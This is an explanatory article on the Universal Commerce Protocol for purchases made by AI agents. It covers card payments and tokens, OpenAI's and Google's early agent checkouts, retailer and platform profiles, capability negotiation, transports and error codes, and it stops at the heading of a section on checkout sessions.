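# How the Universal Commerce Protocol lets AI agents buy from retailers

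## How online checkout works and why AI agents complicate it

Online checkout is the series of steps that turns a shopper's choice on a web page into a paid order. Retailers built it for people, who read the page, type in an address, look at the total and press a button. Since autumn 2025, AI companies have offered programs called agents that do some or all of this for the shopper. The company that runs an agent is called the platform (Google, in the case of Gemini). An online purchase already involves half a dozen parties, and much of the difficulty in letting agents shop comes from adding the platform to them.

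### One purchase, from listing to refund

The documentation of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard for purchases by agents, uses the example of a suitcase that costs $265.50. The retailer's site lists the suitcase with a title, pictures, a price and usually whether it is in stock. The shopper puts it in a cart, which is little more than a list of items and quantities. In most shops a cart reserves nothing, so the price and the stock can still change.

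At this point nobody knows the final price, because the retailer needs a delivery address before it can work out the shipping options and tax. According to *Seller of record*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, the United States has more than 13,000 tax jurisdictions, each with its own rates and exemptions. Discount codes can also change the price, and only some of them can be combined.

When the shopper pays, most retailers use a payment service provider, such as Stripe or Adyen, to charge the card. The Government of Canada's *How card payment transactions work* describes the steps. The retailer's system sends the amount and card details to the provider, which passes them through the card network to the issuer, the bank that gave the shopper the card. The issuer checks for funds or credit, approves or declines the payment, and sends its answer back through the network to the retailer.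 The retailer also has a bank, the acquirer, which accepts card payments for it. Visa and Mastercard connect the two banks. Banco de España's *What's behind a card payment?* explains that they set rules issuers and acquirers must follow, but don't issue cards or act as acquirers themselves. On some other networks, one company both issues the card and processes the payment.

The issuer's approval, or authorisation, only puts a hold on the money. The retailer takes the money in a separate step called capture. Stripe's *Place a hold on a payment method* says a hold on an online card payment usually lasts seven days; if the retailer has not captured by then, the funds go back to the shopper. Hotels, for example, authorise the payment before the guest arrives and capture it at departure. A retailer can also capture less than it authorised, such as $7.50 out of $10.99, and the hold on the rest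 lapses. Shopify's *Payment authorization and capture* says an ordinary online shop can capture at checkout (the default), when the order ships, or by hand, for instance after someone has checked the order for fraud.

Capture alone does not put money in the retailer's account. The retailer's system usually groups a day's transactions and sends them for settlement, in which the processor requests the funds from the issuers. So "paid" can mean that the bank approved the payment, that the retailer claimed the money or that the money arrived, and an agent that reports on an order has to distinguish between these. These stages already confuse people. Shopify warns that a hold can stay on a bank statement for up to 30 days, even after the retailer has cancelled the order.

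The retailer confirms the order, packs the suitcase and hands it to a courier. In UCP's example, the courier leaves the suitcase at the front door, but it turns out to be defective, and the retailer refunds the full price the next day. Because a refund is a new payment back to the buyer, the sample order record keeps the delivery and adds an adjustment of minus $265.50.

### Who answers for the sale

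The seller of record, the party that legally sells to the shopper, owes that refund. According to Stripe's guide to the role, it also calculates and remits the tax, issues the receipt, honours the returns policy and deals with disputes. If the shopper contests the charge with the bank (a chargeback), the seller of record supplies the evidence, bears the loss if the decision goes against it, and pays a fee on top.

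UCP's documentation and Google call this role the "merchant of record". When a shop sells on its own site, the two terms describe the same company, but on marketplaces they can describe different companies. Stripe's *Merchant of record vs. seller of record* gives the example of Amazon, which in some arrangements takes the payment and appears on the card statement, while an independent vendor owns the stock, delivers it and is responsible for faults.

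AI agents can make it unclear who the seller is. A shopper who buys a suitcase inside Gemini may never see the retailer's site and could reasonably assume that Google sold it. Under UCP, the retailer remains the seller, so it needs enough control over price, tax and terms to take responsibility for them.

### Why card numbers become tokens

Many shoppers no longer type in a card number. A digital wallet, such as Google Wallet or Apple Pay, stores their cards and addresses and supplies them at checkout. UCP's term for a company that does this is "credential provider", because it normally gives the other parties a token rather than the card number.

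A thief who copies a card number can try it at any shop. A token stands in for the card details and works only for its permitted use, so it is much less useful to a thief. *EMV® Payment Tokenisation* (2024), from EMVCo, the body that publishes the technical documents for this kind of token, describes restrictions that tie a token to one device, one retailer or one type of use.

Tokens also make lost phones and cards easier to replace. If a shopper loses a phone, its token can be cancelled and a new one added to the replacement phone, without changing the number on the plastic card. If the bank changes the card number, the tokens that retailers have on file can be linked to the new number without the shopper doing anything.

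Some tokens are used only between the retailer and its acquirer, so the real card number still moves through the rest of the system. EMVCo's tokens are used all the way from the shopper's interaction with the retailer to the issuer. In agent shopping, tokens let a platform pass on a payment without holding the card number. Without them, every new assistant would add another store of card numbers that could be hacked.

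### The same purchase between programs

An agent can read a retailer's web page and press the buttons much as a person would. But it then has to infer details from the page layout that structured data would make explicit, and the retailer may have no reliable way to tell which agent is acting for which customer. Alternatively, the agent company's software could communicate directly with the retailer's, and the web already has most of the technology needed for this.

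An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that one program accepts from others, such as "start an order for this item". The requests and replies are often written in JSON, a plain-text format made up of labelled values. For example, UCP's documentation gives the suitcase's price as `"price": 26550`, a whole number of cents. After the sale, the platform could use the API to check every few minutes whether the suitcase has shipped. A webhook makes this unnecessary because the retailer's server automatically sends the platform a message when something happens. GitHub's *About webhooks* makes the same comparison.

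Other parts deal with identity and permission. With a public-key signature, the sender keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. The sender uses the secret key to sign an exact message, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed it and that it hasn't been altered since. A valid signature is evidence of who sent an order, but not that the sender is honest.

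OAuth 2.0 is a standard way of giving one service limited access to an account at another without sharing the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) uses the example of a printing service that needs someone's photos from a photo-sharing site. If the owner hands over the password, the printing service can see everything in the account, and the owner can only revoke its access by changing the password. With OAuth, the owner logs in on the photo site and approves the request, and the printing service receives a separate credential with its own scope and lifetime. A platform can access a shopper's loyalty account at a retailer in the same way. OAuth calls this credential an "access token", but it gives access to an account and is unrelated to card tokens.

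Two newer standards are specifically for agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an agent call a tool, a defined function such as a database search. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and its *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025) compares it to USB-C, a single plug that replaces many. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets an agent talk to another agent, often over several turns. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* illustrates the difference with a car repair shop. A customer's assistant uses A2A to tell the shop manager's agent about a rattling noise, and the mechanic's agent then uses MCP to run a diagnostic scanner. The same organization has hosted both standards since August 2026, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported.

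Neither of them defines a cart, a delivery option or a refund. Two retailers could both offer checkout through MCP but still use different field names, steps and error messages.

### 2,500 connections or 100

*Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, 2026), Google's technical launch post for UCP, calls the result an "N x N integration bottleneck". *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) quantifies the problem. If 50 assistants each connect separately to 50 retailers, they need 50 × 50 = 2,500 connections. If they all adopt one standard, each company implements it once, which makes 50 + 50 = 100 implementations. Adding a 51st assistant would then take one implementation instead of 50 new connections.

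Connecting *n* assistants to *m* retailers takes *n* × *m* integrations without a shared standard and *n* + *m* with one. The standard requires fewer whenever (*n* − 1)(*m* − 1) is greater than 1, which is true of almost any market with several companies on both sides. With one assistant and 50 retailers, however, it requires 51 integrations instead of 50. The argument for a shared standard therefore depends on retailers caring about more than one assistant.

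The figure of 2,500 probably also overstates the work, because many retailers do not run their own checkout software. Shopify runs it for millions of them, so a platform that connects to Shopify's system once can reach many shops.

A bigger problem with the arithmetic is that it counts only code. Companies still decide whom they want to deal with. UCP's documentation describes "permissionless onboarding", in which a platform can approach any retailer without registering first. But to sell through Google at launch, a retailer needed an active account with Merchant Center (Google's system for retailers' product data), eligible products and a completed interest form. A retailer also needs a contract with a payment service provider, which no data format can supply. When real money is involved, somebody also has to test that the programs work together, because two programs can each follow a specification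 correctly and still fail together, for example if they support different optional parts.

Using the same message format doesn't give retailers the same rules. "One protocol cannot force one workflow", Handa (2026) told a web standards audience in *Universal Commerce Protocol*. Ilya Grigorik, an engineer at Shopify, points out that payment options change with the cart, the buyer and the market, that discounts have their own rules about stacking, and that delivery may mean shipping, collection, a split shipment or a pre-order. A standard can give all of these a common form, but an agent still has to handle each retailer's particular options and rules. Grigorik also expects that some purchases will always need a person. Regulation or the retailer's own policy can require one, and the agent then has to hand the shopper over partway through.

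UCP is an attempt at a shared standard for purchases made by AI agents. Google developed it with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart, and released it as open source on 11 January 2026, a few months after the first checkouts inside AI assistants. More than 20 companies endorsed it at launch, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Adyen. It defines how an agent finds out what a retailer supports, builds an order, pays for it and tracks the delivery. The agent and the retailer can exchange messages through an ordinary web API, MCP or A2A. Payments follow published specifications called payment handlers, each covering one kind of payment. Releases are named by date. The first was 2026-01-11, and the current one is 2026-08-25.

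## September 2025 to January 2026: the first checkouts inside AI assistants

On 29 September 2025, OpenAI began letting people in the United States buy from US Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT, a feature it called Instant Checkout. At first, shoppers could buy only one item at a time. In its launch post, *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI said that more than 700 million people used ChatGPT each week and promised that over a million Shopify merchants, such as Glossier and SKIMS, would soon be added.

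Instant Checkout ran on the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which OpenAI developed with Stripe and published as an open standard the same day. Stripe argued that many agents were coming and that retailers could not realistically maintain an integration with each one. Google made a similar argument in January for UCP, the second attempt at a common standard for these purchases.

### What a retailer had to build for ChatGPT

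According to OpenAI's *Key concepts*, a retailer needed a product feed, a checkout that ChatGPT could call and a way to accept OpenAI's payments. The feed is a file listing the retailer's products, with descriptions, prices, stock and delivery options, and ChatGPT uses it for search results. Retailers could update the feed as often as every 15 minutes, but items can sell out between updates, so the retailer's system still had to check the order at checkout.

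Each product in the feed had an `enable_search` switch, which controlled whether ChatGPT could show it, and an `enable_checkout` switch, which controlled whether shoppers could buy it there. A retailer might set them differently because, as Forrester's *A Holiday Season Gift-Wrapped In Agentic Commerce* suggests, it may want to sell one product family inside ChatGPT and send shoppers to a website for another. The feed format came from OpenAI's own documentation, while the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Changelog* (2025) lists only the checkout and payment specifications in the standard's first release.

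Anyone could build software with ACP, but OpenAI admitted only approved partners to Instant Checkout, and those partners also had to pass tests. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* includes checks that the total changes correctly when the shopper picks another shipping option and that the retailer sends updates after the sale.

OpenAI charged retailers "a small fee" on each completed purchase but didn't give the amount. It said products with Instant Checkout got no preference in search results. However, the same post lists Instant Checkout among the factors ChatGPT considers when it ranks several retailers selling the same product, along with price, availability and quality. A retailer without Instant Checkout could presumably rank below a competitor that had it.

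### One order, step by step

OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* illustrates the process with a $3.00 test item going to an address in San Francisco.

1. ChatGPT asks the retailer's system to open a checkout session, the retailer's running record of the purchase. It sends the item's ID, the quantity and the delivery address.
2. The retailer's system sends back the whole order: $3.00 for the item, $0.30 in tax and $1.00 for standard shipping, which makes $4.30. The reply also offers express shipping for $5.00 and marks the session `ready_for_payment`. If ChatGPT had left out the address, the shopper could not have completed the purchase yet.
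3. The shopper switches to express. ChatGPT sends the ID of that option, and the retailer's system returns the whole order again with a new total of $8.30.
4. The shopper confirms. ChatGPT sends a "complete" request with a payment token, the billing address, and the buyer's name and email address.
5. The retailer charges the token through its payment service provider, creates the order and marks the session `completed`. (OpenAI's example of this step goes back to standard shipping and $4.30.)
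6. From then on, the retailer's system sends ChatGPT a webhook whenever the order changes, for instance when it ships or when the retailer issues a refund.

At every step, the retailer's system calculates the total (items, minus discounts, plus shipping, tax and fees), and ChatGPT only displays it. The retailer's system can also return an error if the item is out of stock, the bank declined the card, or the shopper has to sign in first. Each request carries a unique key so that the retailer's system can detect a repeat. Without the key, retrying after a dropped connection might create a second order.

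The protocol's documentation was inconsistent. In OpenAI's version, ChatGPT sends its requests to `/checkout_sessions` and gives the buyer's name in one field. Stripe's *Build the Agentic Commerce Protocol checkout endpoints* uses `/checkouts` and separate fields for first and last names. A retailer that followed Stripe's page exactly could not have processed the requests described in OpenAI's documentation.

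### What the payment token allowed

After the shopper confirms, and before sending the "complete" request, OpenAI has to turn a saved card into something the retailer can charge. Under its *Delegated Payment Spec*, OpenAI sends the card number, or preferably a card network's token for it, to the retailer's payment service provider. It also sends an "allowance", which names the retailer and the checkout session and sets a maximum amount and an expiry time. For the $4.30 order, the maximum would be 430 cents. The provider returns a new token that works once, within those limits.

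Stripe had the first working version, the Shared Payment Token. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the retailer sees only limited card details, such as the brand and last four digits, and the platform can revoke the token at any time. The retailer may also get risk scores, including the likelihood that the card is stolen or that the bank will decline it. One score estimates whether a bot is using the card, which is probably hard to interpret when software relays every order.

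OpenAI said that retailers already using Stripe could accept these payments with as little as one line of code. They still needed the feed and the checkout. Retailers using another payment provider could process Stripe's token through that provider, or the provider could implement OpenAI's specification itself. The first version of ACP accepted only cards.

The retailer remained the seller of record, with the usual duties, and could decline an order. OpenAI compared ChatGPT to a personal shopper who passes information between the customer and the retailer. UCP later divided the roles in the same way, but OpenAI narrowed ACP's scope to product discovery in March 2026, according to AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software.

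### Google's agent goes to the retailer's website

Google's first version, agentic checkout, worked quite differently, starting from Google's existing price tracker. Srinivasan (2025) announced it in *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* on 13 November for shoppers in the United States. The shopper chose an item, including its size and colour, and set a budget. When the price fell within that budget, Google notified the shopper and, if the retailer was eligible, offered to buy the item.

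After the price dropped, the shopper still had to approve the purchase. According to Google's help page, the notification opened a review page showing the original price, the new price, the shopper's target price, the retailer, the delivery address and the payment method. The shopper then had to tap "Buy for me with GPay". 9to5Google (2025) reported that, according to Google's on-screen explanation, an AI agent then went to the retailer's website, checked the price and bought the item.

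The first retailers were Wayfair, Chewy, Quince and some Shopify merchants. They had to accept Google Pay, but Google's announcement mentioned no requirement to build anything like ACP's checkout. It also did not explain how the agent navigated each retailer's checkout. The agent took the shopper's place for the last few steps of a purchase on a site made for people.

The price or stock could change after the shopper confirmed and before the agent bought the item. In a later version of the help page, Google says that if the final price is higher than the total the shopper approved, the purchase fails and the shopper pays nothing. The purchase also fails if the item has sold out or the card has expired.

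On its help page, Google tells shoppers to contact the retailer about cancellations, returns and late deliveries, which makes sense because the retailer is the seller. It gives the same advice to shoppers who receive the wrong item. That seems hard on a retailer that correctly shipped what the agent mistakenly ordered.

### Copilot Checkout

Microsoft followed on 8 January 2026, announcing Copilot Checkout in Microsoft Advertising's *Conversations that Convert* (2026). Like Instant Checkout, it kept the shopper inside the assistant for the whole purchase. PayPal helped bring retailers' products into Copilot and handled card payments and guest checkout, starting on Copilot.com (PayPal, 2026). Shopify and Stripe were also partners.

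Windows Central's *Microsoft and PayPal's Copilot Checkout allows users to make purchases* quotes Microsoft's promise that "merchants stay the merchant of record". The retailers Microsoft named included Urban Outfitters, Anthropologie and Ashley Furniture, as well as Etsy sellers. Microsoft also introduced Brand Agents, shopping assistants that retailers could put on their own sites. PPC Land saw this combination of checkout in Copilot and assistants on retailers' sites as the main difference from OpenAI's and Google's approaches.

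### Why Google and Shopify wanted another standard

Three days later, on 11 January, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced UCP at the National Retail Federation's annual conference. Google and its five co-developers released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change the protocol, including in commercial products. Google's announcement, *New tech and tools for retailers to succeed* (Srinivasan, 2026), listed Best Buy, The Home Depot, Macy's, Flipkart, Zalando and American Express among the endorsers, besides the payment companies already mentioned.

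Some companies were involved in both standards. Stripe, which had co-written ACP, endorsed UCP. Etsy and Shopify, which had been OpenAI's launch partners, co-developed UCP. For a company that sells through many assistants, supporting both was probably safer than guessing which would win.

NRF's *Google deepens AI investments that impact retail* (2026) quotes Pichai telling the audience, "You might wonder why we are introducing another protocol". He said retail needed one that worked at global scale and allowed for the nuances of how people shop. Google's engineers also cited the integration bottleneck, which Stripe had already used to justify ACP.

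Handa and Gupta also emphasised that UCP was meant to cover everything from discovering a product to managing the order. The January release could handle checkout, discounts, delivery, orders and links to customer accounts, but product search joined the standard only in the spring. The "embedded option" was a more immediate attraction for retailers because it let them keep their own customised checkout from the first day.

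Shopify's *The agentic commerce platform* (2026) gave more specific reasons, with examples of what agents would have to handle. Shoppers enter discount codes and loyalty details, choose how often a subscription renews, or agree that a sale is final. A furniture retailer may need the customer to choose a delivery date and time. UCP would give that retailer a standard way to tell the agent what information was missing.

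A comparison with ACP's first version supports Shopify's point, although Shopify did not mention ACP's limits here. When a shopper changed an order, ChatGPT could send new items, buyer details, an address or a shipping choice, but the request had no field for a discount code. The furniture retailer could perhaps have listed every delivery slot as a separate shipping option, but that would have been clumsy. OpenAI and Stripe could have added such fields to ACP, though, so these gaps are a better explanation for why ACP had to expand than for why a second standard was needed.

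Google also had a commercial reason that it did not give. *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2025) described Instant Checkout at its launch as a direct challenge to Google that could eventually take a significant share of its search advertising. If people finish their shopping in ChatGPT, they see fewer ads on Google. An open standard that retailers had helped write gave them a reason to support buying on Google as well.

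Shopify's incentive was the growth in orders from AI agents. In an interview with Modern Retail (2026) later that month, the company said its merchants were getting 14 times as many of these orders as a year earlier. It gave no starting figure there, so the total could have been large or still very small.

### Who could sell through Google that day

No retailer could yet sell on Google through UCP on 11 January. Handa and Gupta describe the new checkout in the present tense, but Srinivasan announced the same day that UCP "will soon power" it for eligible US retailers in the Gemini app and in AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search. Shopify also wrote that selling on Google was "rolling out soon", and that Monos, Gymshark and Everlane would be among the brands to use it, but it described Keen and Pura Vida as already using Copilot Checkout.

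Developers could immediately use sample code that Google published for a demonstration flower shop, where an agent could start an order for a $35 bouquet of roses and apply a 10% discount code. The next day, retailers such as Lowe's and Reebok were due to get Business Agent, a chat assistant on Google Search that answered questions about their products. Shoppers would be able to buy through it only later.

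Google had named only one of its five UCP co-developers, Wayfair, as a launch retailer for its November agentic checkout, though some Shopify merchants could use it too. The first UCP purchases took about another month. On 16 February, Shopifreaks' *Google launches agentic commerce features with Etsy and Wayfair* (2026) reported that US shoppers could buy from Etsy and Wayfair in AI Mode and Gemini. Shopify, Target and Walmart were still "coming soon".

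## January 2026: how an agent learns what a retailer supports

Suppose a shopper asks an agent for a suitcase, and the best match comes from a retailer the platform has never dealt with. Before ordering, the platform has to find out where to send requests, whether the retailer's system can handle things like discount codes, and which payments it accepts. OpenAI avoided most of this problem with Instant Checkout by admitting only approved partners, which all built the same interface. Under UCP, every retailer and platform publishes a file called a profile, and the retailer's system works out what both support. Shopify's Ilya Grigorik compares this negotiation to loading a web page, where the browser lists the formats it can read and the server picks from them.

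### The retailer's profile

A retailer publishes its profile at a fixed address on its own site, `/.well-known/ucp`, so any program that knows the shop's domain can find it. Shopify publishes one for each of its merchants' storefronts. Handa and Gupta's demonstration flower shop had a short profile that listed checkout, discounts and delivery, a single web API, and three ways to pay: Shop Pay, Google Pay and a dummy method for testing.

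Here is a profile for an imaginary luggage shop on the current release, without the links to documentation and schemas:

```json
{
  "ucp": {
    "version": "2026-08-25",
    "services": {
      "dev.ucp.shopping": [
        { "transport": "rest", "version": "2026-08-25",
          "endpoint": "https://luggage.example/ucp" }
      ]
    },
    "capabilities": {
      "dev.ucp.shopping.cart": [ { "version": "2026-08-25" } ],
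      "dev.ucp.shopping.checkout": [ { "version": "2026-08-25" } ],
      "dev.ucp.shopping.fulfillment": [
        { "extends": "dev.ucp.shopping.checkout",
          "version": "2026-08-25" }
      ],
      "dev.ucp.shopping.discount": [
        { "extends": ["dev.ucp.shopping.cart",
                      "dev.ucp.shopping.checkout"],
          "version": "2026-08-25" }
      ],
      "com.example.shopping.gift_wrap": [
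        { "extends": "dev.ucp.shopping.cart", "version": "2026-03-01" },
        { "extends": "dev.ucp.shopping.cart", "version": "2026-06-15" }
      ]
    },
    "payment_handlers": {
      "com.google.pay": [ { "id": "gpay_1", "version": "2026-08-25" } ]
    }
  }
}
```

The first line inside `ucp` gives the UCP release, and the services come next. A service is a group of functions for one line of business, in this case shopping. It has one entry for each way of reaching the retailer's system. The platform adds a standard path to the address in the entry, so it would start a checkout here by sending a request to `https://luggage.example/ucp/checkout-sessions`.

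A capability is a single function, such as cart or checkout. An extension adds to one or more capabilities and names them in its `extends` line. For example, fulfilment (UCP's word for shipping, collection and other delivery options) extends checkout. Entries can also contain settings. A platform that supports order tracking, for instance, uses its own profile to give the web address for receiving delivery updates. The last part lists the payment handlers. Many profiles also contain public keys for checking signatures.

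In January, the same information had a different layout. Capabilities formed a plain list, an extension could have only one parent, and the payment settings initially sat outside the `ucp` object. Google's *Create a UCP profile* (2026) shows the release of 23 January, 12 days after the first, with the payment handlers already inside, although a sentence below the sample still describes them as outside. Software written to read the first layout would have needed changes within two weeks.

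### Adding a function without asking permission

UCP builds capability names from internet domains written backwards instead of keeping a central list of capabilities. In `dev.ucp.shopping.checkout`, `dev.ucp` is ucp.dev reversed, `shopping` is the service and `checkout` is the capability. UCP's governing body controls every name that begins with `dev.ucp`, while the owner of example.com can create any name that begins with `com.example`. Two companies can therefore each publish a gift-wrap extension without their names clashing.

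Grigorik gives the example of `com.loyaltyprovider.points`, an extension that a retailer adopts from the company behind its loyalty scheme. A platform that supports it can let the shopper redeem points. Any other platform gets the ordinary checkout from the same address, without the loyalty fields. The loyalty company publishes the extension's technical description on its own domain, and platforms check that the domain matches the extension's name. According to UCP's August release, this check establishes "provenance, not trust". It shows who controls the name, but the extension could still be badly made.

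Nobody at UCP has to approve such an extension, but it becomes active only if the platform lists it too. The loyalty company therefore has to persuade each platform to support it, which is probably hard for a small firm dealing with Google. A large company like Shopify has a better chance. It already includes its extension to UCP's product search, `dev.shopify.catalog`, in the sample profile it offers agent developers.

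### The platform's profile

A platform can publish its profile at any secure web address. It sends that address with each request, in a header (a labelled line that comes before the main content):

`UCP-Agent: profile="https://assistant.example/profile.json"`

With MCP, the address goes in a `meta` object inside the request instead. Either way, the retailer's system fetches the profile, unless it has a recent copy, and compares it with the retailer's own. The platform therefore does not have to register first.

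A platform's profile can be very short. The example in Shopify's *Define your agent profile*, written for the April release, contains only a version and the checkout capability. The August release also requires sections for services and payment handlers, though these can be empty.

Each new address from an unknown platform makes the retailer's server fetch a file, so an attacker could send thousands of them to keep the server busy. UCP recommends that retailers limit the resources they use on unknown platforms and exempt a list of known ones. A retailer's system can also return HTTP status 503 ("try again later") and fetch the profile in the background. Other parties must be able to cache a profile for at least 60 seconds, and the profile cannot contain settings for one shopper or one purchase.

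Any program can put Google's address in the header, so retailers need signatures or another form of authentication to verify who sent the request.

Google's flower shop demonstration shows what the messages look like, but the server does not seem to have negotiated anything. The sample request points to a placeholder address with no real profile behind it, and the replies list checkout as the only active capability even after the shop accepts a discount code.

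### Working out what both sides share

The retailer's system decides which capabilities are active. In the August release, it does so in four steps:

1. Keep each capability in the retailer's profile that also appears, under the same name, in the platform's.
2. For each of these, find the versions that both sides list and choose the latest. If they have no version in common, drop the capability.
3. Drop every extension that has no parent left.
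4. Repeat step 3 until nothing more drops out.

Suppose a platform contacts the luggage shop. The platform supports everything in the shop's profile except checkout, and it has only the older version of gift wrap.

| Function | Parents | Retailer's versions | Platform's versions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | None | 2026-08-25 | 2026-08-25 | Active |
| Checkout | None | 2026-08-25 | Not listed | Dropped in step 1 |
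| Fulfilment | Checkout | 2026-08-25 | 2026-08-25 | Dropped in step 3 |
| Discount | Cart, checkout | 2026-08-25 | 2026-08-25 | Active |
| Gift wrap | Cart | 2026-03-01, 2026-06-15 | 2026-03-01 | Active, version 2026-03-01 |

Both sides support fulfilment, but it drops out because its only parent, checkout, is no longer available. Discount also had checkout as a parent, but it stays because it still has cart. The March version of gift wrap is the only one both sides support, so they use it. The shopper can now fill a cart through the agent, enter a discount code and add gift wrap, but will presumably have to visit the shop's website to choose delivery and pay.

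A second round of step 3 removes nothing here. If the shop also had an extension for booking delivery slots, with fulfilment as its parent, the second round would remove that extension because fulfilment would already be gone. Each round either removes something or ends the process, so the process always finishes.

Small differences between profiles can change the result. In UCP's examples, fulfilment extends only checkout, but in the sample platform profiles in Shopify's *Agent profiles and UCP negotiation*, it extends both checkout and cart. If the luggage shop's profile did the same, fulfilment would stay in the result. The algorithm does not specify which profile's `extends` line applies when the two disagree, though it is probably the retailer's, since step 1 starts from the retailer's list.

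Versions have to match exactly, even if the June version of gift wrap could handle messages written for the March one. A mismatch affects only that capability and anything that depends on it. For example, one Shopify test profile lists fulfilment with a version dated 2099, and Shopify's system drops fulfilment and keeps the rest.

The algorithm in UCP's January release matched only names, not versions. A separate rule had retailers accept platforms on the same version or an older one. By the April release, UCP (2026) had added an exact version match and allowed extensions to have several parents.

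The retailer's system includes in each reply only the part of the result that concerns the request. For example, a reply about a cart lists cart and discount but leaves out order tracking, even if both sides support it. A platform should therefore not conclude from one reply that a capability is unsupported.

### Four ways to send the same data

Negotiation settles what the two sides can do together. They also need a way to exchange messages, which UCP calls a transport. It has four:

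| Transport | How it works |
|---|---|
| REST | The platform sends ordinary web requests, for instance to `/checkout-sessions` |
| MCP | The agent calls a tool, such as `create_checkout` |
| A2A | The platform's agent exchanges UCP data with an agent run by the retailer |
| Embedded | The platform shows the retailer's own page inside its interface, and the page and the platform exchange messages |

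A retailer chooses which of these transports to offer, and the platform picks from those. The Universal Commerce Protocol's documentation suggests REST for ordinary server-to-server connections and MCP for AI agents. Unlike the others, the embedded transport starts from a link in one of the retailer's replies.

The order data stay the same across all four transports because UCP does not let any of them define its own fields. A transport definition can name operations, such as creating a checkout, but it has to refer to a shared set of schemas for their contents. The suitcase's price is therefore 26550 in the `price` field whether the platform uses REST or MCP, although an MCP reply puts the whole order inside an extra layer called `structuredContent`. UCP also has to define a new discount field only once.

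A retailer and a platform can support all the same capabilities but share no transport. Google's sample retailer profile lists only REST, while Shopify's sample agent profiles list only MCP. Even on the same UCP release, a retailer that copied Google's profile and a platform that copied one of Shopify's could not do business until one of them added the other's transport.

### How extensions change the message

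A schema is a file that defines which fields a message can contain, which are required and what kind of value each one takes. UCP's base checkout schema covers the items, totals and status of a purchase, but has no field for a discount code. The discount extension adds that field, and its schema has one part for checkout and another for cart.

After negotiation, the platform fetches the base schema and the schemas of the active extensions. It combines them with an instruction called `allOf`, which makes a message valid only if it satisfies every schema. In the luggage example, a cart must satisfy the base cart schema, the cart part of the discount schema and the March version of the gift-wrap schema.

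This works because the schemas normally allow fields they do not define. The base cart schema has no rule about gift wrap, so a message can include a gift-wrap field and still satisfy it. However, `allOf` can only add requirements. If a base schema allowed only three values for a purchase's status ("open", "completed" and "expired"), an extension could not add "on hold", because any message with that value would still fail the base schema. UCP's guide for schema authors therefore recommends open text fields, with the usual values documented, wherever the list of values might grow.

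An extension can also specify which versions of UCP or its parents it requires. Once the platform has the schema, it drops any extension whose version requirements are not met, then checks again for extensions without a parent.

The combined schema determines what the agent can do. When a platform lists only checkout, Shopify gives the platform's agent tools with no input fields for delivery or discounts. This probably reduces mistakes, because the AI model cannot fill in fields it isn't given.

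Schemas describe individual messages but not the sequence in which they should arrive. *Strabo* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2026) rewrites UCP's checkout in a formal language for describing interactions and connects the result to Google's sample retailer. It identifies several assumptions that UCP leaves unstated, including that a platform waits for the reply to each request before sending the next. If a platform changes an order and immediately sends the request to complete it, a network delay could make the second request arrive first. The retailer might then accept the order without the change, even though both messages are valid under the schema.

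### When negotiation fails

UCP has five error codes for negotiation. With REST, each comes with an HTTP status, the three-digit number that web servers put at the top of every reply:

| What went wrong | HTTP status | UCP code |
|---|---|---|
| The profile's address is missing or malformed, or does not resolve | 400 | `invalid_profile_url` |
| The retailer's system could not fetch the profile | 424 | `profile_unreachable` |
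| The profile breaks the required format | 422 | `profile_malformed` |
| The retailer does not support the platform's UCP version | 422 | `version_unsupported` |
| The two sides share no usable capability | 200 | `capabilities_incompatible` |

The last one looks odd, because 200 normally means success. UCP uses it here because the retailer's system read both profiles and completed the comparison, even though it found no shared capabilities. A platform therefore has to read the message as well as the HTTP status. The `capabilities_incompatible` code also applies when the two sides share some capabilities but not the one a request needs. The platform in the luggage example would get it if it tried to start a checkout, even though carts work.

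Any of these replies can include a `continue_url`, a link to the retailer's website. UCP recommends linking to the most relevant page available: the cart or checkout for a failed purchase, the product or search results for a failed search, and otherwise the home page. Without the link, the agent may have little to offer the shopper except the retailer's name.

In January, a retailer's system reported an unsupported version as if the checkout needed input from the shopper, even though shoppers can't update the platform's software. The current error is clearer, but the August documentation shows its contents in two formats, so a cautious developer would write software that accepts both.

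Developers can try some of these failures with faulty profiles that Shopify publishes. One has no version, another has no capabilities and a third is not valid JSON. A fourth is too large, and Shopify rejects it with `profile_too_large`, a code that is not in UCP's list. (UCP's documentation puts typical profiles at under 5 kilobytes and advises against setting a limit below 128 kilobytes.) The test for an unsupported version uses 2026-01-11, UCP's first release. Retailers would have accepted this version under January's rule, which required them to accept platforms on older versions.

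Shopify has since added 2026-08-25 to the versions its storefronts advertise, but it has not changed the capabilities it supports. A shop's profile can therefore list the latest release without listing that release's newest functions.

### What is not in a profile

A profile contains no prices, stock levels or delivery costs, so the platform has to request them separately. The profile does list payment methods, but some may not be available for every cart. For example, a retailer that accepts "buy now, pay later", but not for subscriptions, has to remove that option from a cart that contains a subscription.

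The profile also leaves out most of the retailer's own rules. It can show that a shop supports carts, but not that the shop sells a certain screw only in lots of 100. In the August release, the retailer's system can include such a rule in its reply about the cart, so the platform can apply it to the next request.

Sfiris (2026), in *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce*, argues that retailers need a separate system to apply such rules consistently, because UCP covers the exchange but not the decision behind it. For example, an agent may find a product that is not ready for checkout. Sfiris built a version of this system and tested it on seven invented cases in which the price, stock, returns policy or another detail changed after the system had approved an action. Each time, the system blocked the action until it had made a new decision. These tests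 show that the design can work, but not how often real shops have this problem.

A profile also does not show whether the retailer will accept a particular platform. UCP lets retailers set their own access rules, and they can turn away platforms they do not know or require a contract first. An agent could read in a profile that the retailer supports checkout, send a valid request and still be refused. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a paper on another agent network, makes the same distinction between successful negotiation, which shows that two systems can communicate, and business permission, which needs a separate check.

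## January 2026: how a checkout session becomes an order

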